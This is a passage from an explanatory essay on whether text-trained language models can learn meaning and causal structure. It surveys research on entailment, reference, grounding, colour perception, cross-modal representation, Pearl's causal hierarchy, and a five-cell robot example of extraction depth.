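| John has a cat | John has two cats | 1/12 |
| John has a cat | John has a cat | 5/12 |

The first two probabilities are equal, so having two cats entails having a cat. The last two differ, so having a cat doesn't entail having two. Someone could infer both facts from the frequencies without knowing what a cat is.

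Real people usually try to tell their listener something. The proof therefore also covers speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of saying it, following an account of conversation by the philosopher Paul Grice. For them the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. A more general theorem in the same paper covers any relation of meaning. A perfect predictor's probabilities determine the relation as long as any two rival interpretations of the language would make some text more or less likely. This is the condition from the example of the islanders who swapped "coconut" and "mango". Only a swap so complete that it changes the probability of no text at all is beyond a perfect predictor, though the theorem gives no method for working out the rest.

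Real learners are far from perfect. In 2022, Merrill and his co-authors estimated that detecting entailment between four-word sentences by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A neural network can generalize instead of counting, but the test requires the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. People rarely do this, so training does little to make a model's estimate accurate, and Merrill and his co-authors doubted that real models would pass.

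Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using four large collections of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. The scores separated entailed sentences from the rest better than chance or sentence length did. But the theory had predicted that entailed sentences would be less likely continuations, and they were more likely.

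The team thinks the theory was wrong about people. They estimate that a speaker who strictly avoided redundancy would produce a sentence that already followed from the previous ones at most about once in 100,000 sentences. In real text, they found that between 0.24% (Wikipedia) and 1.88% (news) of sentences followed from the five before them. People often restate things, for instance when they explain something.

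A test that works only after someone reverses its sign is weaker evidence than one that works as predicted. Entailed sentences also tend to share words and a topic with the sentence before, which could make them likely continuations regardless of how much of their meaning the model has grasped. But models that predicted text better generally did better on the reversed test, and one model's scores rose throughout its training. These models plausibly picked up something about entailment, but the experiment can't show how much.

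The grounding objection is about how words relate to things, whereas entailment is a relation between sentences. Whether grasping relations between sentences amounts to grasping meaning depends on what meaning is. Philosophers have proposed at least three ways a model's words or internal states could have meaning.

### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning comes mainly from reference. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They also know what a postage stamp is, yet nobody has considered everything that could be one. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, and intelligent ants might use a scent. These stamps would all have the same role, since someone would pay for one and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called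 conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning from how its concept relates to others, such as payment and delivery.

If that is right, a model could learn a lot about meaning from text, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the Moon's movement. They add that we can tell what a model means only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or objective. They don't claim that models have everything people have. The octopus, for example, doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but they think it may have other parts of the concept.

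The main objection is that one pattern of relations can fit different things. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" if it interacts with "true" and "false" in the right way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that an electronic component called an AND gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages, which don't refer to anything. The pattern also fits "or". An AND gate outputs a high voltage only if both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", this is the truth table for "and". If high voltage stands for "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, which is the truth table for "or".

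Durt argues in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that someone can learn part of what "shehnai" means by hearing that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, but only if they already understand some of those words. Harnad's Chinese dictionary illustrates the same problem. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that, even on theories that locate meaning in inference, meaning requires some interaction with the world, such as someone pointing and saying "this is a cat".

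The objection refutes the claim that relations are all there is to meaning. It is weaker against Piantadosi and Hill, who count reference as one optional part of a concept's role. Text also contains more than logical patterns. Swapping "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" leaves the logic intact, but it would imply that people mostly write what they believe to be false. A learner that expects people to mostly tell the truth can rule out this swap. Each further fact about how people use language rules out more swaps, though more than one interpretation may remain.

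### Reference through a community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that a model doesn't have to work out what its words refer to. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article, where he saw Peano's name for the first time. The ants have said nothing about anyone, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this.

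Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference, because the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. According to externalism, a view developed by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. A language model gets the name from the same community. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings in its training data are more than bare form, because each has a history that connects it to things, whether or not the model has access to that history.

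Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer, because the model might not count as a member of the speech community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye press this point with an example from Kripke. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, their use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some intention of this kind may be necessary, but say it must be undemanding, since children manage it without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

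Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that text alone can't connect words to the world. In "A bat is stuck in the window", they say, only the speaker's intention settles whether the bat is an animal or sports equipment, and a model encodes "bat" as the same vector in both cases. A transformer does start with the same vector, but attention then changes it to fit the surrounding words, as Keller and Eisenmann's example of the same word showed. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these states can affect what it writes next. They may not amount to intentions, but they give the model a way to tell the meanings apart, so the argument that it has none fails.

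Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same parameters as one trained on English. This is a good objection to the view that the parameters alone fix what the words mean, but externalists don't hold that view. In Putnam's best-known example, people on another planet use "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, both populations have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet the word refers to a different liquid on each planet.

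The larger problem with Mandelkern and Linzen's reply is that a model could refer to things and still understand very little. Luke, for example, refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller asked a different question, which was whether a learner could find out what words mean from form. Someone can accept that the word "coconut" refers to coconuts when a model writes it, and still doubt that the model has learned what a coconut is.

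### Grounding through training history

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply a similar idea to the states inside a model. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including a connection to the senses and to movement, and shared understanding between speakers. They think the problem for language models is referential grounding, which an internal state has when it is about something in the world without anyone having to interpret it.

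Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories that explain what an internal state represents by its causes and history. Certain nerve cells in a frog fire when a fly passes. On these theories, the cells represent flies, or something like small moving prey, because they carry information about such prey and evolution preserved them for that reason. Training can select a model's internal states in a similar way. Pretraining keeps whatever improves the prediction of text, whereas human feedback can reward an answer for being right about the world. If a rater prefers the answer with the correct boiling point of ethanol, training favours internal states that track the actual boiling point. They conclude that some text-only models, particularly those trained with human feedback, have what grounding requires.

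A critic can answer that raters reward what they believe or like. If they share a misconception, training rewards it as if it were true, so the states it favours may track the raters' opinions more than the world. This weakens the argument that human feedback connects a model's words to the world, but developers also use rewards that don't depend on opinion. For example, they can run a program the model has written and reward the model if the program passes a set of tests. The reward then depends on what the code does when it runs, information that Bender and Koller's Java learner lacked.

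Coelho Mollo and Millière say that grounded states aren't enough for understanding. Their account would counter the claim that nothing inside a text-trained model could be about the world. It doesn't establish how much of the world those states capture, which researchers can measure.

### Colour and the senses

Colour is a good test because psychologists have already mapped how similar colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared this map with the vectors that language models such as BERT produced for English colour words. They used colour chips that English speakers had named, and put the names into simple sentences for the models. Distances between the vectors matched distances on the map significantly better than chance, though far from perfectly, and the match was better for warm colours than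 for cool ones. People write about orange in much the same contexts as red, so text contains some information about which colours look alike.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could attach such a structure to something outside ordinary text. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), they gave GPT-3 examples that paired colour names with the three numbers computers use for red, green and blue light. They then asked it to name new colours, including some whose names hadn't appeared in the examples. Web pages often list these numbers beside colour names, so GPT-3 could have memorized them. To rule this out, they rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but kept the relations between colours. The largest version of GPT-3 still did much better than it did when the pairings were random, while small models mostly failed.

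The two experiments used models that are now several generations old, but they show that text can teach a model roughly how colours relate to each other without teaching it which point in the colour space is red. GPT-3 needed examples for that, and even the examples represented colours only as numbers.

Research with blind adults suggests that people can learn a lot about colour through words. For *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim and colleagues interviewed about 20 people who had been blind from birth and a similar number of sighted people. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but both groups reasoned alike about why things have their colours. They judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they drew similar conclusions about imaginary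 objects from a remote island. Kim and colleagues infer that conversation conveys explanations of colour better than individual facts about it.

This is strong evidence against the idea, which they trace to John Locke, that people born blind can only memorize facts about colour. It doesn't show that text would be enough for a learner with no other experience, because the participants had handled bananas, travelled in cars, and spent their lives talking with people who answered their questions.

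Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) looked beyond colour in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They had models rate about 4,400 words on scales that thousands of people had used before. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word names through sight or smell, or how much they use a hand or foot in dealing with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the non-sensory scales, less close on the sensory scales and least close on the scales for bodily movement.

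Memorization is unlikely to explain the pattern, because models that had memorized published ratings should have done about as well on smell as on pleasantness. The title is too strong, however, since text-trained models did recover some sensory information. Models also trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision. This is consistent with images helping, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways too.

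### Whether pictures and text lead to the same structure

Some researchers think the gap between text and the senses will shrink as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things; in this analogy, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same reality.

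Their theoretical argument starts from co-occurrence. Certain training methods lead a network to treat two items as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict:

similarity(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

If pictures and words were both complete, one-to-one records of the same events, this quantity would be the same for a pair of pictures as for the matching pair of words, so networks trained on either would learn the same structure. But real captions are far from complete, and one like "A dog on a beach" fits millions of photographs.

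To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took about 1,000 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption according to a language model. They counted how many items were on both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. That is low, although two unrelated models would score only about 0.01. Huh and colleagues say it is unclear whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

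Later work gives the hypothesis some support. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to convert one text model's vectors into another's without any matching pairs. Both models were trained on text, however, so their agreement may reflect the way people write. Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried the harder case of pictures and words in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025). In many cases, they could match categories of images to their names using only the distances within each set.

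That result bears directly on Bender and Koller's thought experiment about the jumping dogs, where nothing connects the photographs to the text. If pictures and words have similar enough structures, a learner could in principle match them unaided, much as a walker can match an unlabelled map to the landscape by the shape of the coast. But Schnaus and colleagues worked with small sets of categories and looked for sets that were likely to match, and describing a photograph requires much more than that.

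Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on the broader hypothesis. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to millions of items and found much less agreement between vision and language models. The remaining agreement was on broad categories, such as which pictures show dogs, and not on finer detail, such as which dogs are alike. Newer language models also didn't continue the upward trend in agreement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger and colleagues report that common measures of agreement rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement about overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items were close neighbours remained.

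Text and images seem to share some structure, but the evidence that models trained on each converge on one common representation is now weaker than it looked in 2024. Even if the representations matched perfectly, a text-only model would be like someone with an unlabelled map and no landscape to compare it with.

### What training on images changes

Bender and Koller's argument does not apply to most leading models, because they now learn from images as well as text. A model that has learned from millions of captioned photographs should be able to count the jumping dogs in a picture.

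Such a model hasn't necessarily learned meaning as Bender and Koller define it, because a photograph isn't a communicative intent. A picture of a salt cellar can help a model learn what "salt" refers to, but not that "Can you reach the salt?" is usually a request. Conversations contain better evidence of that, because people react when someone misunderstands them. Human feedback may help too, since it depends partly on whether the model did what the user wanted. Both could help a model that has never processed an image.

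Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. One common training method rewards a model for matching pictures to their captions. The model receives each picture as an array of numbers, and it might succeed partly by learning which words photographers tend to use for pictures with a lot of orange in them. The numerical input is a weak objection to grounding, though, because the brain also receives only signals from the eye. For grounding, it matters whether the model's states depend on what is in front of the camera and whether the model uses those states to get things right. A camera normally ensures the first, but the model has to learn the second in training.

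## Whether correlations can yield knowledge of causes

A photograph of a wet street doesn't show whether rain or a burst pipe made it wet. Whether a learner with only correlational data could find out depends on what counts as correlational. If the term includes the results of experiments, the learner can sometimes identify the cause. If it excludes them, there are proofs that the data can't settle causal questions without further assumptions. Text doesn't fit neatly into either category, because much of it reports experiments that other people did.

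### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining how things might have gone otherwise. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he gives "What will happen if we double the price?" as a question about doing. Old sales figures may not be enough to answer it, because the seller may have raised prices only when demand was already high.

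A made-up example shows how the levels differ. A bar keeps a record of 1,000 evenings.

| | Music | No music |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 400 | 100 |
| Not crowded | 100 | 400 |

At the level of seeing, the bar was crowded on 80% of evenings with music and 20% of evenings without it. Anyone who hears music from the street can use these figures to guess whether there will be a free table.

The owner wants to know what would happen if she played music every evening. Pearl writes this as P(crowded | do(music)), where "do(music)" means that someone turns the music on regardless of what else is happening. If music attracts customers, the answer is 0.8. But perhaps the staff put music on when the bar fills up. Then the answer is 0.5, because half of all evenings are crowded and the music makes no difference. Both explanations produce the same table, and recording more evenings would only repeat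 its proportions. The owner could find out by tossing a coin each evening to decide whether to play music.

Suppose she does this and finds that music does attract customers, with the same 80% and 20% as before. Last Tuesday there was music and the bar was crowded. Would it have been crowded without the music? Perhaps the bar fills up regardless on 20% of evenings, fills up only with music on 60%, and stays quiet regardless on 20%. The chance that Tuesday would have been crowded anyway is then 20 out of 80, or 25%. But the bar could instead fill up only with music on 80% of evenings and only without it on the other 20%, which makes the chance zero. The coin-toss results fit both possibilities, because she can never observe the same evening both with and without music.

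### What observation leaves open

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that this problem is general. Its causal hierarchy theorem implies that answering a question at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. This holds for almost every system of causes, meaning that a system drawn at random has probability zero of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing. Whatever system produced a set of observations, some other system would have produced the same observations but responded differently to an intervention, so more observations or computing power wouldn't solve the problem.

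An imaginary drug illustrates the danger of inferring causes from correlations. In the patients' records, 74% of those who took it survived, against 32% of those who didn't. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. It looks good in the records because doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, and in this example only resistant patients get high blood pressure.

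The theorem applies to a learner that makes no causal assumptions. Someone who knows that blood pressure is the only thing connecting the doctors' choices with the patients' chances can get the right answer from the same records. The method is to compare patients within each blood-pressure group and then weight the groups by their share of the population:

P(survive | do(drug)) = Σ P(survive | drug, group) × P(group)

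| | Share of patients | Survived with drug | Survived without |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

The calculation depends heavily on this assumption, which the records can't confirm. If the doctors were also influenced by how ill a patient looked, the calculation could give the wrong answer.

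Other assumptions can also let us infer causes from correlations. Rain and a neighbour's sprinkler may be uncorrelated, while each is correlated with wet grass. If we assume that causal influences don't exactly cancel out, we can conclude that the wet grass causes neither. With only two variables, the shape of the random variation sometimes reveals the direction of causation, provided that the relationship has a suitable form. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't rule out all inference of causes from observation, since much of the research in their field is about when such inferences are sound.

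So a learner can extract causes from passive records only if it has the right inductive bias. This is a more specific version of what Wolpert's theorem implies about learning in general. This requirement makes the narrow reading of Chen and colleagues' sentence hard to defend as an account of intelligence, since intelligent beings know a great deal about causes.

### Parrots that recite causes

A language model's training text includes statements about causes as well as passive records. An encyclopedia may state that temperature falls with altitude, a fact that somebody once worked out from measurements. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call the presence of such statements a possible "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem. A model can learn which of them go with which questions.

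They conjecture that this is the only way language models get causal questions right. On their account, a model answers correctly when its training text contained the fact and repeating it lowered the training loss. They add that learning from physical measurements is arguably what we mean by "understanding", while reading an article about them isn't. They don't claim to have proved the conjecture. A proof would require tracing the causal facts in the training text, which they consider nearly infeasible, so they tested how well models answered causal questions instead.

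One test had 20 questions about causal chains, such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% right, and two other models got 50% and 20%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-3 got every question right after seeing a few worked examples, and GPT-4 did so without any. However, an earlier version of the paper was already online, and GPT-4 may have trained on it.

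In another test, the models had to reconstruct known causal diagrams on subjects such as health, driving and cancer by answering questions about each pair of variables. The results were uneven, and GPT-3's diagram could change considerably when the researchers reworded the question. One would expect this from a system that has learned how people phrase causal claims but lacks a stable representation of what causes what.

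A smaller test, which replaced the letters in the chains with invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", fits the conjecture less well. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly without worked examples. It couldn't have memorized what a Quab causes, so it must have applied a pattern of reasoning to new terms. It may well have learned that pattern from text, but applying it to new terms isn't reciting. The questions stated the causes, though, so the test didn't show that GPT-4 could discover causes itself.

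The distinction between measuring and reading is also too strict. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it by reading or hearing it, and have never seen the data. We don't usually say that they fail to understand it for that reason alone. We might if they couldn't use the fact, for example to work out what would happen to cancer rates if a country banned cigarettes.

### Learning to experiment by watching

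Text also describes how people discover causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to be a scientist just by reading about earlier experiments.

One experiment used small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, in which some variables affected others. The connections changed in each round. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned to imitate the expert from recordings, without acting in these worlds itself during training.

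In every recording, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in worlds where D was an important cause of E. The network ran the experiments, found the connection and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy significantly better than they matched simpler rules, including rules based on correlations. In a version with ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered, it also learned to experiment only on those five, even when that combination hadn't appeared in training.

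This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contained the results of interventions and the network could intervene during the test. Follow-up experiments showed that merely observing during the test wasn't enough. The network had passively learned a method for finding causes, which it could then apply to causes it had never encountered.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, which had learned only by predicting text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features. The researchers then tested Chinchilla on the third. It succeeded when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not without them. The researchers had selected the examples for how well they worked on the two familiar features, so a prompt with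 unselected examples might have done worse.

Another of their experiments suggests why explanations help. They trained networks on scenes where the rewarded object had a unique colour, a unique shape and a unique texture, so the rewards alone couldn't reveal which feature mattered. Some networks also had to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When the researchers later put the three unique features on different objects, those networks chose the object with the unique shape. The explanations gave them information that the rewards didn't, but whoever wrote the explanations had to know which feature mattered.

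Lampinen and colleagues argue that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them. This is the best reply to the claim that a text-trained model can't get beyond the level of seeing. It has limits because the worlds they tested were tiny and had no feedback loops, and the expert always experimented well. Real text also contains badly run experiments and confident causal claims that nobody has tested.

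### Words as difference makers

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, makes the stronger claim that next-token prediction itself resembles an experiment. Someone in an unfamiliar room can find out which switch controls which lamp by flipping one switch at a time while leaving the others alone. John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference. Pietsch thinks training does something similar with words, by comparing a huge variety of sentences.

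For example, a training text might contain the sentence "The English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'." Other sentences replace "German" with "French" and end in "chien", or replace "dog" with "cat" and end in "Katze". Another replaces "word" with "token" and still ends in "Hund". A model lowers its loss by using "dog" and "German" to predict the last word and ignoring whether the sentence uses "word" or "token".

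Pietsch thinks the same process can separate causes from mere correlates. Suppose a street is wet exactly when it rains, but predictions based on whether people are wearing raincoats are right only 95% of the time. A model given data on whether it rained should ignore the raincoats, since relying on them even slightly would add errors.

But this works only if the text mentions the rain. If it mentions raincoats and leaves out the weather, a good predictor should use the raincoats. If the street is wet half the time, a predictor that ignores the raincoats has an average loss of one bit per prediction, compared with about 0.29 bits for one that uses them. Training on such texts therefore favours relying on raincoats, even though handing out raincoats would not make a street wet. Pietsch accepts that his method requires the text to contain, or at least reflect, all the relevant circumstances,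 and that this condition can fail. He regards the success of language models as evidence that it usually holds. Their success shows that the text contains enough to predict the next word, which is a weaker condition than containing the causes of the events it describes.

His account is most convincing about language, where changing "German" to "French" changes which word a competent writer would put next. But learning what affects a writer's choice of words is different from learning what affects the street, except where writers base their words on knowledge of the causes.

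### What success would require

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system that keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The bar illustrates why. A gambler hears whether music is playing and can bet that the bar is crowded. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of a crowd is above 60%. The gambler learns that tonight the owner will play music whether or not the bar is crowded. If music attracts customers, the chance of a crowd is 80% and the gambler should bet. If the staff merely play music in response to crowds, the chance is 50% and the gambler shouldn't. The table is the same in both cases, so a gambler who reliably gets such bets right must know something that isn't in it.

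Richens and Everitt show that an observer could reconstruct the causal model from such decisions. The observer varies the changes gradually, for instance by letting a weighted coin decide whether the owner interferes, and notes when the agent's decision switches. If the agent always chooses perfectly, the reconstruction is exact for almost all environments. If the agent falls short of the best possible result by at most δ, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities stay within a limit that shrinks to zero as δ does and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

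The theorem makes demanding assumptions about the agent and its task. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and know what has changed. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a bet, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended. No one has shown that a language model meets these conditions, so the theorem doesn't establish that any current model has learned causes. Agents that cope with fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal model.

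Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as the model. Maudlin's enormous look-up table would qualify if it listed the right decision for every change. The theorem therefore concerns what information a system has picked up, not how the system stores or uses it.

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and three co-authors prove a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. Before the agent pulls the lever 100 times, an observer lets it choose between two goals, having the door open at most r times or having it open more than r times. A capable agent switches its choice when r is around 30, so the observer can infer the probability it is acting on. Longer goals allow a more precise estimate. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of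 its environment and that the environment's rules stay fixed. It doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals, because they can succeed without predicting much. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that can't observe everything and agents whose choices are partly random.

These theorems favour neither side of the parrot dispute. They support Chen and colleagues' idea that performance can be evidence of deep extraction if the tests include enough real changes. But they also imply that a learner can't be fully robust if its data and biases don't determine the direction of causation.

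### Children as experimenters

Alison Gopnik, the psychologist who holds that babies learn by running experiments, thinks language models lack the most important source of new causal knowledge, which is direct feedback from physical reality. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who has written with her, sets out her view in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* People explore the world and discover useful things, and language models help them pass these discoveries on, as writing, libraries and internet search do. The models can summarize and combine what people have found, but without direct feedback they are poorly placed to discover how a new or changing world works.

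Much of the evidence about children comes from a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called "blickets", on top. In a 2001 study by Gopnik, David Sobel, Laura Schulz and Clark Glymour, young children saw one block set off the box by itself. A second block did not set it off by itself, but the box did go off when both blocks were on it. The children tended to say that only the first was a blicket. They had taken into account that the second block seemed to work only when the first was also on the box, much as the analyst of the drug records compared patients within each group.

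In that study, though, an adult placed the blocks, so the children were learning from someone else's interventions. Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Schulz (2011) studied what preschoolers did on their own. Some children learned that every bead activated a toy, and others that only some beads did. The researchers then gave them all beads joined in pairs. The second group was more likely to pull a pair apart and test each bead separately, which the first group rarely tried to do. Four-year-olds can evidently design a simple experiment when they are unsure what causes an effect.

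Gopnik and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy have compared people with models. In one task from 2023, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the most similar to a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. On problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and GPT-4 about 76%, while some older models did much worse. These results support a difference between those models and children, but hardly a sharp boundary. The task tested whether the children and models could think of a new use for a familiar object, and neither group ran any experiments.

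Lampinen and colleagues cite a closer comparison, in which Kosoy and others gave artificial agents a version of the blicket problem. An agent that had learned only by imitation did badly, and another kind did somewhat better, but only when the researchers forced it to explore. Lampinen's own networks, however, learned to explore by imitating examples that contained exploration. So Gopnik may be right that children have a drive to experiment that pretraining doesn't supply, but wrong that a text-trained model can't learn how to experiment.

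Her view also depends on what counts as feedback. A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from the world in the lasting way a child does. But within a conversation, it can run a program, receive an error message and try something else. Lampinen's networks used the results of their experiments in this way, with no further training.

### When the model acts

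Reinforcement learning also trains a model on the results of its own actions. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of doing and ordinary learning from examples at the level of seeing.

Suppose the model in the drug example has learned from records that leave out blood pressure. After the words "the patient took the drug", it gives survival a probability of 74%, which is correct for patients whose doctors chose the drug. If the model recommends the drug to everyone, only 25% will survive, because its recommendation, unlike a doctor's, is no evidence that a patient is resistant. Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed this kind of error in 2021 and argued that, in general, expert demonstrations alone can't prevent it. Training the model on the results of its own recommendations, including the 25% survival rate, could correct the error.

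The main limit on what reinforcement learning adds is that some experiments would be too dangerous to run. No one would train a model by letting it prescribe drugs at random, for example. Developers use reinforcement learning where actions are easy to try and their results are easy to check, as in programming. A model can learn what its edits do to programs by changing one line of code and running the tests to see whether the change fixed the problem. For medicine or economics, it still relies mostly on what people have written.

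### Tests of causal inference

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested causal reasoning with made-up systems, to avoid rewarding models for remembered facts. They told 17 models which variables were correlated and which correlations disappeared when other variables were held fixed, then asked whether a causal claim followed. The models did little better than chance. Further training on such problems raised their scores a lot, but the scores fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. The models had apparently learned features of the test that had little to do with causation.

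*CLadder* (2023), by Jin and another group of colleagues, covers all three of Pearl's levels with about 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were calculated from causal diagrams. Some questions used invented words or causes that contradicted common sense. GPT-4 got a little over 60% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. It got about 70% when the prompt led it through the steps of a causal analysis.

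These scores, like those of Zečević and colleagues, are good evidence that the models of 2023 often talked about causes more competently than they reasoned about them. They are poor evidence about today's systems, because developers have replaced those models several times since. A high score on CLadder also would not show that a model can discover causal structure, because each question supplies the structure and the probabilities, and the model only has to calculate. In Lampinen's artificial worlds, by contrast, the network had to find the structure by experiment before it could use it.

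## What depth of extraction means and how to measure it

CLadder and similar benchmarks count correct answers, but a system can answer correctly for shallow reasons. The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always says something sensible. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the one it is having with a tester, and prints the next line. It could pass for a person for the whole hour. Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

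Like Maudlin's look-up table, the machine would be far too big to build. Block accepted this, because he needed only a conceivable machine to show that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

A real model is too small to store such a table, so it must rely on regularities that many conversations share. This shows that it has extracted some structure, but not how deep that structure is.

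### A robot on five cells

Depth is easier to define in a small world. A robot starts in the middle of a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Each move takes it one cell left (L) or right (R), and it can't leave the row. A learner reads records of the robot's moves and has to predict which moves are legal next. It could learn this at four levels of depth.

| Level | What the learner has picked up | Where it fails |
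|---|---|---|
| Stored strings | The exact histories in its records | Any new history |
| Local regularities | "After RR, R is illegal" | LLRR, for example |
| Collections of partial rules | Many such rules, with exceptions for longer patterns | Long or unusual histories |
| The generating process | Cell = 3 + number of Rs − number of Ls | Nowhere |

Storing strings soon becomes hopeless, because there are 78,732 legal histories of 20 moves and nearly 10²⁴ of 100 moves.

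The local rule is correct after RR, which takes the robot from cell 3 to cell 5. It is wrong after LLRR, because the robot has gone to cell 1 and back to cell 3, where it can still move right. If the robot chooses legal moves at random, RR leaves it on cells 3, 4 and 5 equally often in the long run, so the rule is wrong two times out of three.

Adding exceptions for longer patterns fixes some errors but not all of them. RRLRLRLR ends on cell 5 and LRLRLRLR ends on cell 3, although their last six moves are identical. Any rule that uses only a fixed number of recent moves will fail if the robot goes back and forth for long enough. A learner that tracks the robot's position gets all these cases right.

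A common but poor test of depth is to check whether the move to which such a learner assigns the highest probability is legal. A learner can always pass this test without tracking which cell the robot is on, by predicting the reverse of the last move, since the robot can always go back where it came from.

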